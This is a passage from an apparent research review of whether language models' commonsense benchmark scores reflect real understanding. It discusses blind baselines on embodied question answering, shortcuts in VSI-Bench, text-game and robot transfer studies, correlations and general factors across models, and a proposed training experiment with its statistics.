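| GPT-4 with a list of objects and their positions | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4 with written descriptions of the images | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4V, with the images themselves | 49.6 | 41.8 |
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 |

GPT-4 earned a third of the available points without any visual input. GPT-4V, the version that can process images, scored 16 points higher in the memory setting but only 6 points higher in the active one. The researchers tested GPT-4V on only 500 of the questions because their access to the model was limited.

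When a model with access to visual information declined to answer, the researchers substituted the blind model's answer. GPT-4 with descriptions or object lists declined up to 55% of the time, so those scores include a good deal of guessing. GPT-4V declined much less often. In the active setting, a program sent the agent towards unexplored areas regardless of the question, so the models never had to decide where to look. The results therefore don't cover the part of the task where common sense should help most.

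The models did best on questions about function, such as how to cool down a room, where they averaged 45.6. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the good results on this and two similar categories to the common sense of large models. On questions about function, models with visual information did little better than GPT-4 without it, which suggests that knowledge from text carries over to questions about real homes.

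Spatial questions were among the hardest. In an example from Meta's *OpenEQA* announcement (2024), someone watching television on the living room couch asks which room is directly behind them. The models guessed almost at random, even when given images from a tour of the home.

Newer models have closed much of the gap with people in the memory setting. Wizwand's results page, *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames*, lists Gemini 3 Flash at 76.8 and Qwen 3.5 Plus at 74.1. The best model is now 10 points behind people, compared with 37 in 2024. The page has no question-only score for either model, so some of the improvement could come from better guessing, but that alone is unlikely to account for the full 27 points.

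Progress has been slower when the agent has to explore. The highest score in Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on A-EQA 1.0 (test)* is 58.3, set by MetaNav in April 2026 and 27 points below the human score. A harder test suggests that a stronger language model isn't enough to close the gap. In *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), an exploration method called 3D-Mem answered only 32.67% of 150 new questions correctly, even with the recent model GPT-6.1-sol. The scoring was stricter than OpenEQA's, since an answer had to be exactly right and an agent that ran out of moves got no credit.

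### Knowing about kitchens and seeing one

One OpenEQA question asks whether the microwave door is propped open, and the correct answer is "no". A person who had never seen the kitchen would also answer "no", because people normally shut microwave doors. This is common sense about homes, and a model deserves some credit for having it. But a blind model, which answers without seeing the kitchen, would also say "no" when the door was open. If nine microwaves in ten are shut, it scores 90%, and only the kitchen with the open door can distinguish it from a model that uses the images. A good blind score can therefore reflect knowledge of homes without being evidence of perception.

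In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of knowledge from patterns that exist only in a benchmark. They studied VSI-Bench, where a model watches a video of an indoor scene and answers questions about distances, sizes, directions and numbers of objects. A model can estimate a refrigerator's height from what it has read about refrigerators, but the fact that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions is specific to the benchmark.

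They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small model that processes video, on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with the same templates, then tested it with and without the video. The debiased version of the benchmark leaves out the 54% of questions that were most predictable from simple statistics.

| Benchmark and model | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
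| Original, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Little of the rise from 36.7 to 57.1 is clear evidence of better spatial understanding. The score without the video rose by nearly as much, so only 1.6 of the 20.4 points clearly depended on seeing the video. On the debiased version, 5.7 of 17.4 points did. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the scores with and without the video at 12.4, so the gap widened on the debiased version because of which questions were removed.

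Brown and colleagues also tested whether a blind model already knows the answers or learns them from the benchmark. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of the test questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every question. On VSI-Bench, this raised the blind score of Qwen2-7B from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, which relies more on factual knowledge, the score hardly changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Blind success on MMMU seems to come from what a model has already learned, while on VSI-Bench much of it comes from patterns in the questions.

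Shortcuts and common sense can be hard to tell apart. The researchers point out that dishwashers barely vary in size, and suggest that designers could leave out questions about them. A model that learns this from other test questions has found a shortcut, but it has also learned something true about dishwashers. Removing such questions therefore makes VSI-Bench a worse test of common sense, even though it improves the benchmark as a test of vision.

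### Right answers from an agent that got nowhere

An agent with a camera may also answer questions without relying on what it sees. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, look for an object in each of 200 simulated episodes. The model then answered 800 multiple-choice questions about what an agent would have seen on a correct route, such as whether a sink came into view before a houseplant. The researchers kept the questions the same and varied the information available to the model.

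| Information available to the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 33.0 |
| Answer options only | 39.0 |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room | 45.4 |
| Question, options and images from its own exploration | 45.5 |
| Question, options and selected images from the correct route | 57.4 |

The agent didn't find any targets. It travelled about one metre on average, and 172 of its 200 runs ended because it was stuck. This was partly due to the rules, which ended a run after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. The failure didn't show in the agent's answers, and anyone who saw only the 45.5% would think it was well above chance at remembering its journey.

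The model's total scores with and without images are nearly identical, but its scores on individual types of question differ widely. When asked whether an object existed along the route, it scored 57.5% blind and 40.7% after exploring. When asked whether an object had gone out of view by the end, it scored 36.3% blind and 61.8% after exploring. The exploring agent had not followed the route, so the 61.8% probably reflects a preference for one of the answers. The comparison is not exact, because the blind model was given the name of the target's room, which the exploring agent didn't get when it answered.

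The choice of images may also have distorted the 57.4% score. In 69 of the 116 questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images supplied equalled the number of rooms. A model could therefore score 59.5% on the 116 questions by counting the images without looking at them. But for some questions about disappearing objects, the selected images left out the later moment when the object was gone, so the model could not have seen the right answer.

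Garg and colleagues suggest putting objects in unusual rooms to measure how much a model relies on expectations. A bath in the kitchen, like the open microwave, would show whether the model answers from what it knows about houses in general or from what it sees in this one. Another approach, used by the benchmark EXPRESS-Bench according to *ERQA-Plus* (2026), is to evaluate whether an agent's exploration was relevant to the question and sufficient to answer it.

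### Explaining an experiment and doing it

Text-based games have no visual input, so a failure can't be due to poor visual perception. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced one to test whether models that answer school science questions can also apply the science. For example, a model may correctly answer that an ice cube on a stove will melt, but in the game it has to type commands to find the ice, put it in a suitable container, take it to the stove and turn the stove on. The game has ten locations, up to 200 types of object and 30 tasks. A score of 1 means the agent completed the task, and lower scores give credit for steps along the way.

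| Agent | Parameters | Preparation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of permitted actions | – | None | 0.03 |
| DRRN | 1.5 million | Playing the game | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | 5.5 million | Playing the game | 0.11 |
| CALM | 131 million | Expert demonstrations, then playing | 0.05 |
| Two T5 agents | 11 billion | Science questions, then expert demonstrations | 0.08 each |

DRRN scored twice as high as T5 models with more than 7,000 times as many parameters. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that agents need to learn by interacting with an environment. However, the comparison includes no T5 agent trained without the science questions, so those questions may have helped a little, harmed a little or made no difference. DRRN also learned from the consequences of its own actions, while the T5 agents only imitated demonstrations.

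DRRN also had the advantage of choosing each action from a list of permitted ones, which makes every move a multiple-choice question. But the list can't explain why the T5 agents did so badly. They used it too, to discard impossible commands, and KG-A2C outperformed them without it.

Two nearly identical tasks are a better test of whether an agent uses its knowledge. In one, the agent has to find out whether a named object, such as a metal fork, conducts electricity. In the other, the object is an "unknown substance", so the agent has to build a circuit and see whether a bulb lights up. An agent that knows metal conducts can skip the circuit in the first task and put the fork straight into the right box. One T5 agent scored 0.05 on the named object and 0.04 on the unknown one, and the other scored 0.05 on both.

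The agents therefore gained almost nothing from being told what the material was. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents failed at more basic things, such as finding their way around and keeping liquids in containers, and never reached the point where the fact about metal would have helped. The low scores show that training on science questions had not given the agents the everyday skills that the experiments required. They don't show that the agents lacked the scientific knowledge, or that they could use it only to answer questions.

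Other text games test household knowledge more directly. Murugesan and colleagues created TextWorld Common Sense, which Wang and colleagues describe as a game in which an agent tidies a house by putting things where they usually belong, such as a hat on a hat rack. A multiple-choice question could test whether the agent knows where the hat goes, but in the game the agent also has to know how to pick it up and get it there.

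### Text-based games in 2026

Agents have become much better at ScienceWorld. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 50% to 55% of the games in three runs. On ALFWorld, a simpler set of text-based household tasks, it completed 87% to 91%.

*Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a success rate differs from a score that rewards partial progress. But since a completed task earns the full score of 1, an agent that completes half the tasks must average at least 0.5 on the 2022 scale, about three times DRRN's 0.17. The new agent also practised in the game, so its success is no evidence that skill at answering questions carries over.

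General-purpose models can play such games without practising them first. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 model configurations on 122 games, telling them little more than to aim for the highest score. The current version also includes long games played by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best models did well on the games made for research, which include ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. On the 54 adventure games written for human players, no model reached 25% of the available points within 100 steps.

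That figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some of these games take more than 500 steps to finish even for a player who knows the solution. Many of the mistakes that Cui and colleagues describe also have little to do with common sense. A model may repeat a command that the game has just rejected, or try to use an object it left in another room. The average score on a trivial game, in which the player only has to repeat commands, correlated at 0.79 with the score on the whole collection. Keeping track of a long series of moves seems to matter a great deal, although stronger models are probably better at both.

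Scores from different studies of the same game are hard to compare because the agents get different kinds of help. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent playing ScienceWorld can ask where an object is and get a list of rooms ranked by likelihood, which it would otherwise need common sense to guess. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests agents on ALFWorld with and without a list of permitted actions, which shows how much they depend on being given options.

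None of these studies trained a model on textual commonsense questions and then tested it in a simulated house or a household game. ScienceWorld comes closest, but its questions were about science and it didn't compare the trained model with an untrained copy. For stories, researchers could compare RoBERTa before and after training on synthetic questions. The embodied studies include no such comparison, so they test whether models have the knowledge and manage to use it, but not what practice at answering questions adds.

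### Does practice with embodied questions improve a robot?

Robotics researchers have tested a related kind of transfer, from answering questions about what a robot sees to controlling its movements. Developers now build many robot systems by further training a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to output movements. Some first train the model on extra tasks, such as answering questions about a robot's surroundings, hoping it will then control the robot better.

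In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They turned 24 models into robot controllers in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each, and trained them all on the same demonstrations. Some were ordinary vision-language models, while others had already been trained further on one of seven skills, including embodied question answering, pointing at objects and estimating depth. They then measured how often each controller succeeded at simulated tasks such as picking up a carrot or stacking a cube.

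The extra training made the models better at the skills themselves, but this did not reliably make them better controllers. This result is clearer than ScienceWorld's because the researchers could compare the same model with and without the extra training. General ability was also a poor predictor of control performance. Kosmos-2, an older model, beat the stronger Qwen2.5-VL in some of the simulated environments.

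This evidence has limits. After the extra training, the researchers retrained every parameter on robot demonstrations, which may have overwritten some of what the model had learned. They chose difficult tasks, but all of them were simulated. Many of the tasks also require little common sense, since the instruction names the object to pick up. A robot told to tidy a room would have more use for common sense, such as knowing where things belong.

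Other kinds of earlier training did help. Controllers that started from a vision-language model consistently did better than controllers trained from scratch, so something from training on images and text carries over to movement. Wang and colleagues also cite work on environments that simulate the same house in text and in 3D. Practice in the text version helped agents in the 3D one, though they had practised acting rather than answering questions.

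Zhang and colleagues traced the main weakness to the model's image-processing part. Controllers did much worse if that part stayed fixed during robot training, while the language-processing part mattered less. Training the image-processing part on information about movements consistently improved the controllers, even if that part then stayed fixed while the rest of the model learned the robot's tasks.

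## Do commonsense scores predict performance on other tasks?

In the robot experiments, a model with weaker general scores sometimes controlled the robot better. If such reversals are common, a high commonsense score is a poor reason to choose a model for anything else. Score prediction compares many models on both a benchmark and an outside task, which can show whether the benchmark has criterion validity, meaning that its scores predict performance on that task. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses an easier standard: how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark for the same capability. Two benchmarks can meet that standard just because the same shortcut works on both.

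### How size can make unrelated tests agree

Studies of this kind usually compare rankings. If $n$ models take two tests without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

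The scores below are invented. The two tests, commonsense questions and translation from Latin, have little knowledge in common.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Commonsense questions (%) | Latin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 48 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 45 | 38 |
| C | 8 | 60 | 52 |
| D | 30 | 68 | 71 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 66 |

Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Someone who saw only the last two columns might conclude that common sense helps with Latin. But both scores mostly follow size, which has a rank correlation of 0.9 with each test. A partial correlation removes the part of each ranking that size predicts. If $A$ and $B$ are the tests and $S$ is size, it is

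$$\rho_{AB \cdot S} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AS}\,\rho_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AS}^2)(1-\rho_{BS}^2)}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.81}{0.19} \approx -0.05$$

For anyone who already knows a model's size, its commonsense score adds practically nothing to a prediction of its Latin score.

### Twenty-three models and eight tasks

Gevers and Daelemans applied both measures to their 23 models, which have public weights and 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models come from the Pythia, OPT, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. They tested each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PhysicalIQA, on a revised version of each benchmark, and on eight outside tasks.

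| Task | What the model has to work out | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | Which type of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 |
| False Beliefs | What a misinformed character believes | about 192 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
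| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a dialogue | 60 |
| TRIP | Which story is physically possible | about 100 |

The researchers used as controls parts of the grammar test BLiMP, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and questions from MMLU-Redux on algebra, formal logic and college mathematics.

A model's answer was always the option with the highest average log probability. Four of the tasks use the same few answers again and again, such as the names of emotions, and a model might favour one merely because the word is common. For these tasks the researchers used the score

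$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{N/A})$$

where $x$ is the item, $y$ is an answer, and the second term is the answer's log probability when "N/A" replaces the item.

Commonsense scores predicted performance mainly on a few tasks. Most of the significant positive correlations were with False Beliefs and TRIP, and there were also some with SARC7 when the researchers measured accuracy. For CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial and Indirect Requests, no positive correlation remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Some correlations with Implicature were negative on macro-F1, a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight.

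The benchmarks would therefore be of limited use for choosing a model. PhysicalIQA was the best predictor, with an average rank correlation of 0.38 across the eight tasks. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places out of 23, compared with 7.7 for two random orderings. The researchers also compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task, dividing the number of models in both lists by the number in either. The average never exceeded 0.25. One shared model gives 0.2, so someone who picked a benchmark's three best models would typically have got about one of the task's three best.

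If SocialIQA measures social common sense, it should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones, and PhysicalIQA should do the opposite. Overall, however, pairs with matching subjects correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs. Scores on the mathematics and logic questions in MMLU-Redux also predicted performance on False Beliefs, which involves working out what a misinformed character believes and doesn't require algebra.

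### Two answers from the same scores

No correlation stayed significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and scores on the control tests. Some remained large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

Their last analysis was more favourable. They fitted a prediction formula to five of the families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They measured the result with

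$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a model's real score, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted score and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value.

Using only model size and the control tests as predictors gave an $R^2$ for accuracy of −0.283 on False Beliefs and 0.040 on TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised these to 0.483 and 0.451. More than a third of the gain on False Beliefs only brought $R^2$ up to zero, the level reached by always predicting the average. Presupposition reached 0.242. Implicature and Indirect Requests were predictable only on macro-F1, TimeDial only on accuracy, and CEI and SARC7 on neither.

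These results can both be right because the controls differ. The partial correlations remove all differences between families, while the prediction formula can use them. A benchmark that mainly separates older families such as OPT from newer ones would therefore improve the formula's predictions but show no partial correlation. The control tests may also be too hard to measure general ability well in models of this size, many of which probably score near chance on graduate-level science and college mathematics. The commonsense scores could then improve the predictions simply by measuring general ability better.

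Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks. In both, a model picks the option that fits a described situation, whereas tasks such as Implicature depend on subtler matters of context and intention. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the two successful predictions weaker evidence of general common sense, because benchmark skill would also transfer best to the most similar tasks.

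### Did repairing the benchmarks help?

Gevers and Daelemans compared four benchmarks with revised versions, which are usually made so that scores will be more meaningful. For three of the four pairs, models kept nearly the same ranking, and the revision predicted performance on the outside tasks no better than the original. GoldenSwag keeps only about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions, the revised SocialIQA also leaves out faulty items, and the other two revisions reword the originals.

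That isn't surprising for the filtered versions. If a faulty question lowers every model's score by about the same amount, removing it raises all the scores without changing the ranking. The repaired score is still a fairer estimate of how many questions a model can answer.

The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, which predicted performance on False Beliefs much less well than the original did. Its rank correlation with that task was 0.351, compared with 0.883 for WinoGrande. If rewording had removed shortcuts and left a purer measure of understanding, WinoWhat would more likely have had the higher correlation. One possible reason for theLower correlation is that WinoGrande's shortcuts also work on False Beliefs. Another is that weak models score close to 50% on WinoWhat, so their order is largely due to chance.

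### How much can 23 models show?

With 23 models, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. Controlling for size, family and general ability raises the threshold to about 0.5, and correcting for many comparisons raises it further. The study could easily miss a moderate relationship, so the lack of significant partial correlations is weak evidence that there is no relationship.

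The short tasks add noise. On CEI's 31 items, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{31}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

Errors of that size change the ranking and pull correlations towards zero. But test length can't explain the whole pattern, because Presupposition has twice as many items as TRIP and correlated less well with the benchmarks.

All the scores also come from log probabilities. Gevers and Daelemans chose this method because it scores every task the same way and avoids the uncertainties of grading written answers. But most users would expect a model to write its answer, and its ranking might change if it had to.

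The newest models in the study date from 2024. Commonsense scores may be less predictive of performance on other tasks among the best models of 2026. When several models score within a few points of humans on WinoGrande, chance and errors in the answer key can determine which one ranks first.

Even a perfect study of this type would not measure training transfer. Suppose that practice on commonsense questions raised every model's score on Indirect Requests by 10 points. The models' ranking would not change, and a correlation of zero would stay at zero, even though the practice had helped every model. In the Latin example, the correlation is 0.8 although practice on one test would not help a model on the other. The weak correlations therefore don't contradict the experiment in which synthetic questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the Story Cloze Test by almost 20 points.

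### One ability behind many scores

Mathematics questions can predict a test of false beliefs because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people, and call what the tests share a general factor. In the simplest version, model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is the test's loading, which measures how closely the test follows that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The factor accounts for a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the differences between models on the test.

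*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The commonsense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlated at 0.95, but WinoGrande correlated almost as strongly with questions on US history (0.89) and with a mixture that included marketing and computer security (0.91). Because commonsense scores also predicted scores on school and professional subjects, the correlation between HellaSwag and WinoGrande is weak evidence that both measure common sense in particular.

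A shared question format explains only part of this. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that require a written answer, still correlated at 0.69 with scores on WinoGrande.

Model size also explains part of the agreement between tests. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and adjusting for size in the same study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu (2026) in *One Capability or Many*. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for size. Still, much of the agreement remained after the adjustment, so differences in training or design must matter as well.

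The pattern also holds for newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu analyzed 96 configurations of frontier models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a July 2026 leaderboard. The benchmarks cover paid work, academic knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. The first of three factors explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and newer models scored higher on it. Adjusting for release date lowered this share to 59.6%, but the drop was uncertain and may not be real. A single average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the differences in scores on the four tests of paid or agentic work. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

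*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors rather than one, and a lower average correlation of 0.56. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a coding test and a hard knowledge test were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, though correlations in that analysis could be based on as few as five models. The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the statistical rule for deciding which factors to keep.

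### Is the general factor common sense?

The general factor, rather than common sense, could explain the correlations. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the test with the highest loading on this factor, 0.96, mixed statistics, algebra and econometrics. An ability that such questions measure best can hardly consist mainly of everyday knowledge, such as what people do about spilled food. If HellaSwag predicts TRIP only because scores on both depend on this factor, a good mathematics test might predict TRIP nearly as well, and the correlation is no evidence that HellaSwag and TRIP draw on the same everyday knowledge.

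But a generally able model can also have common sense. A large model trained on a lot of text presumably knows more about both algebra and kitchens than a small one does, so controlling for size or general ability also removes real differences in everyday knowledge. The partial correlation could fall to zero even if that knowledge were useful in every task. The failure of the correlations to hold up under these controls is therefore evidence against commonsense benchmarks measuring a separate ability, but it leaves open whether the models have general common sense.

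Ilić and Gignac leave a similar question open. They doubt whether their factor represents intelligence, because models may do well through achievement (expertise from extensive training on similar material) rather than by solving new problems. Correlations among finished models' scores can't distinguish these two explanations.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

A general factor also depends on which models are tested, so it can change when new ones are added. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by describing the questions first, using 18 scales that rate how much a question demands of an ability or type of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. One scale covers everyday knowledge, separately from the sciences and other academic subjects, and another covers reasoning about other minds. GPT-4o rated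 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Other models' results don't affect this number. The scales also show that tasks can make different demands even when models' scores on them rise together. For example, questions that demanded a lot of everyday knowledge tended to demand less quantitative reasoning.

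The researchers ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they trained a small program to predict which questions the model would get right. The program used the questions' ratings, including one for how easy a question is to guess. The researchers measured its success with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen question the model got right higher than a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Random predictions would give an AUROC of 0.5.

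| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A Llama model trained on the text of the questions scored 0.79 on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the later version in *Nature*, reports that predictions on new tasks were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

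The new-benchmark result gives some support to the idea of general abilities, because a model's successes and failures on other tests help predict how it will do on an unfamiliar one. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 could partly reflect skill at particular benchmarks, although Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to combinations of demands that were missing from the training questions. The result also doesn't isolate common sense, because the program used all the ratings together.

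The ratings may help explain one of Gevers and Daelemans' weak results. TimeDial's questions had uniformly low demands, and capable models are likely to get similar scores on a test whose questions are all about equally easy.

### Damaging one skill to test another

To test whether two skills use the same parts of a model, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) damaged the parts that one of them seemed to depend on. The skills were theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Across 48 models, average scores on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did.

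The researchers then searched 20 of the models for units whose activity differed between two kinds of story. Both kinds involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. In one story of the first kind, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to complete a sentence about where he will look first. A story of the second kind is about printed bus schedules that are out of date. In each model, the researchers set the units that differed most to zero, up to 1% of the total. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed.

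Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the comparison units did. This is stronger evidence of a shared ability than a correlation across models, because damaging part of a single model leaves its size and training unchanged. The units probably do more than help with choosing between two options, since the contrasting stories also ended in such a choice.

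The researchers predicted that the damage would hurt pragmatics more than general language ability, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. The effect also depended on which stories they used to find the units. Damaging units found with stories about communicative intent did not have the expected effect.

The result only partly agrees with that of Gevers and Daelemans, whose commonsense benchmarks predicted performance on pragmatic tasks poorly. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared pragmatics with tests of mental-state reasoning, which are more closely related to it, and averaged over 38 datasets, which reduces noise. They too used only multiple-choice tasks scored by log probabilities.

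Removing the units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and how they change. Some of the shared units may therefore do this simpler task. A model that lost track of the keys would fail the question about Tom even if it understood that people look for things where they left them.

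## Which experiments can separate general ability from benchmark skill?

If a model writes better stories after training on commonsense questions, the cause could be the facts in the questions or the practice at choosing answers. A researcher can separate these causes by varying each independently and measuring the effect on a task without answer options.

### A two-by-two training experiment

Suppose the target task is to read the start of a short story and write the next sentence. In one story, Alex has just spilled her dinner on the floor. A sentence passes if it makes everyday sense, so one in which Alex fetches a mop or calls the dog would pass, but one in which she sits down in the mess to read would fail. The researcher prepares 1,000 such stories and writes down the everyday fact each one depends on. The graders don't know which model wrote which sentence.

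The researcher then trains four copies of the same model. Two copies get the facts behind the stories, one as plain text and one as multiple-choice questions. The other two get unrelated facts, again as text or as questions. These scores are invented:

| Facts in training | As plain text (%) | As questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the stories | 60 | 68 |
| Relevant to the stories | 62 | 72 |

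The untrained model scores 60%.

Practice with questions about irrelevant facts adds 8 points. It must have taught the model something broader than new facts or a habit of comparing options, such as how to draw on knowledge it already had, because the training contained nothing about spilled food and the story task has no options. Relevant facts add 4 points when the model learns them from questions (72 against 68) and 2 when it learns them from text (62 against 60). A study that tested only the untrained model and the copy trained on relevant questions would show a gain of 12 points, and readers might credit all 12 to new commonsense knowledge.

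Further training can make a model worse. For example, training RoBERTa on ATOMIC's facts in plain text lowered its scores on most benchmarks. With real data, the copy trained on irrelevant text would show how much of a difference in scores comes from such damage. It looks redundant here because it scores the same as the untrained model.

All four copies should also take a multiple-choice test on the relevant facts, with newly written questions. This shows whether the training taught the facts at all. Together, the two tests separate the three possible explanations for a high benchmark score:

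| What training gives the model | Do relevant facts help on the question test? | Do relevant facts help on the stories? | Do irrelevant questions help on the stories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General common sense | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Knowledge that works only in question format | Yes | No | No |
| Statistical cues | No | No | No |

The comparison is biased if one set of facts is better training material than the other. To correct for this, a researcher can split the stories into halves, A and B, and train one copy of the model on the facts behind A and another on the facts behind B. Each set is then relevant to one half and irrelevant to the other. If the facts behind A are clearer or more varied, the copy trained on them gains on both halves, and this advantage cancels out when the researcher averages the two comparisons.

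The two formats should also carry the same information and use the same training objective, unlike those in the 2020 comparison of plain text with ranking. A researcher could train every copy of the model to predict the next word and add the wrong answers to the plain text, as in "losing weight is for being healthier, not for buying things in store".

A harder problem is that a fact can't improve a model's answers if the model has already learned it, and any large model's training data includes text about mops. The researcher could keep only the facts that the untrained model gets wrong, but these may be unusual or disputed. Facts about invented objects would certainly be new to the model, but they may not test common sense, which is knowledge people already share.

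The SocialIQA results of Ma and colleagues come close to this design, if we treat facts from ATOMIC as relevant and facts from the other graphs as irrelevant. Using relevant facts instead of irrelevant ones raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the facts were written as text and by 8.3 when they were written as questions. Switching from text to questions raised accuracy by 5.5 points with irrelevant facts and by 9.2 with relevant ones. But SocialIQA is itself a multiple-choice benchmark, so we can't tell from these results whether either gain would carry over to stories. The ATOMIC set was also more than three times as large as the other, so its size may explain some of the gain from relevant facts.

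### Is a difference of four points real?

With 1,000 stories, the standard error of the difference between 72% and 68% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1000} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{1000}} \approx 2 \text{ points}$$

if we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the relevant facts may have added nothing.

The samples aren't independent, however, because both copies continue the same stories. Most stories are easy for both or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about the difference. A paired analysis uses only the stories on which the copies disagree. Suppose that the copy trained on relevant facts passes on $b = 90$ stories where the other fails, and fails on $c = 50$ where the other passes. The difference is still 4 points, but with $n = 1000$ stories its standard error is

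$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{140 - 1.6}}{1000} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

and the interval narrows to between about 1.7 and 6.3 points.

This accounts only for chance in the choice of test stories. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second copy trained on the same facts would score differently. Ma and colleagues trained their models three times with different random seeds, and the 95% intervals around their average scores ranged from ±0.2 to ±2.3 points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points from training alone. Five runs of each copy would reduce this to 0.9 points, but adding more stories wouldn't reduce it.

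It takes much more data to show that relevant facts help more as questions than as text. In the invented scores, that advantage is only

$$(72 - 68) - (62 - 60) = 2 \text{ points}$$

and it depends on four uncertain numbers. Treated as independent, they give a standard error of 3 points. The researcher would need about 9,000 stories to bring it down to 1 point, or somewhat fewer with a paired analysis.

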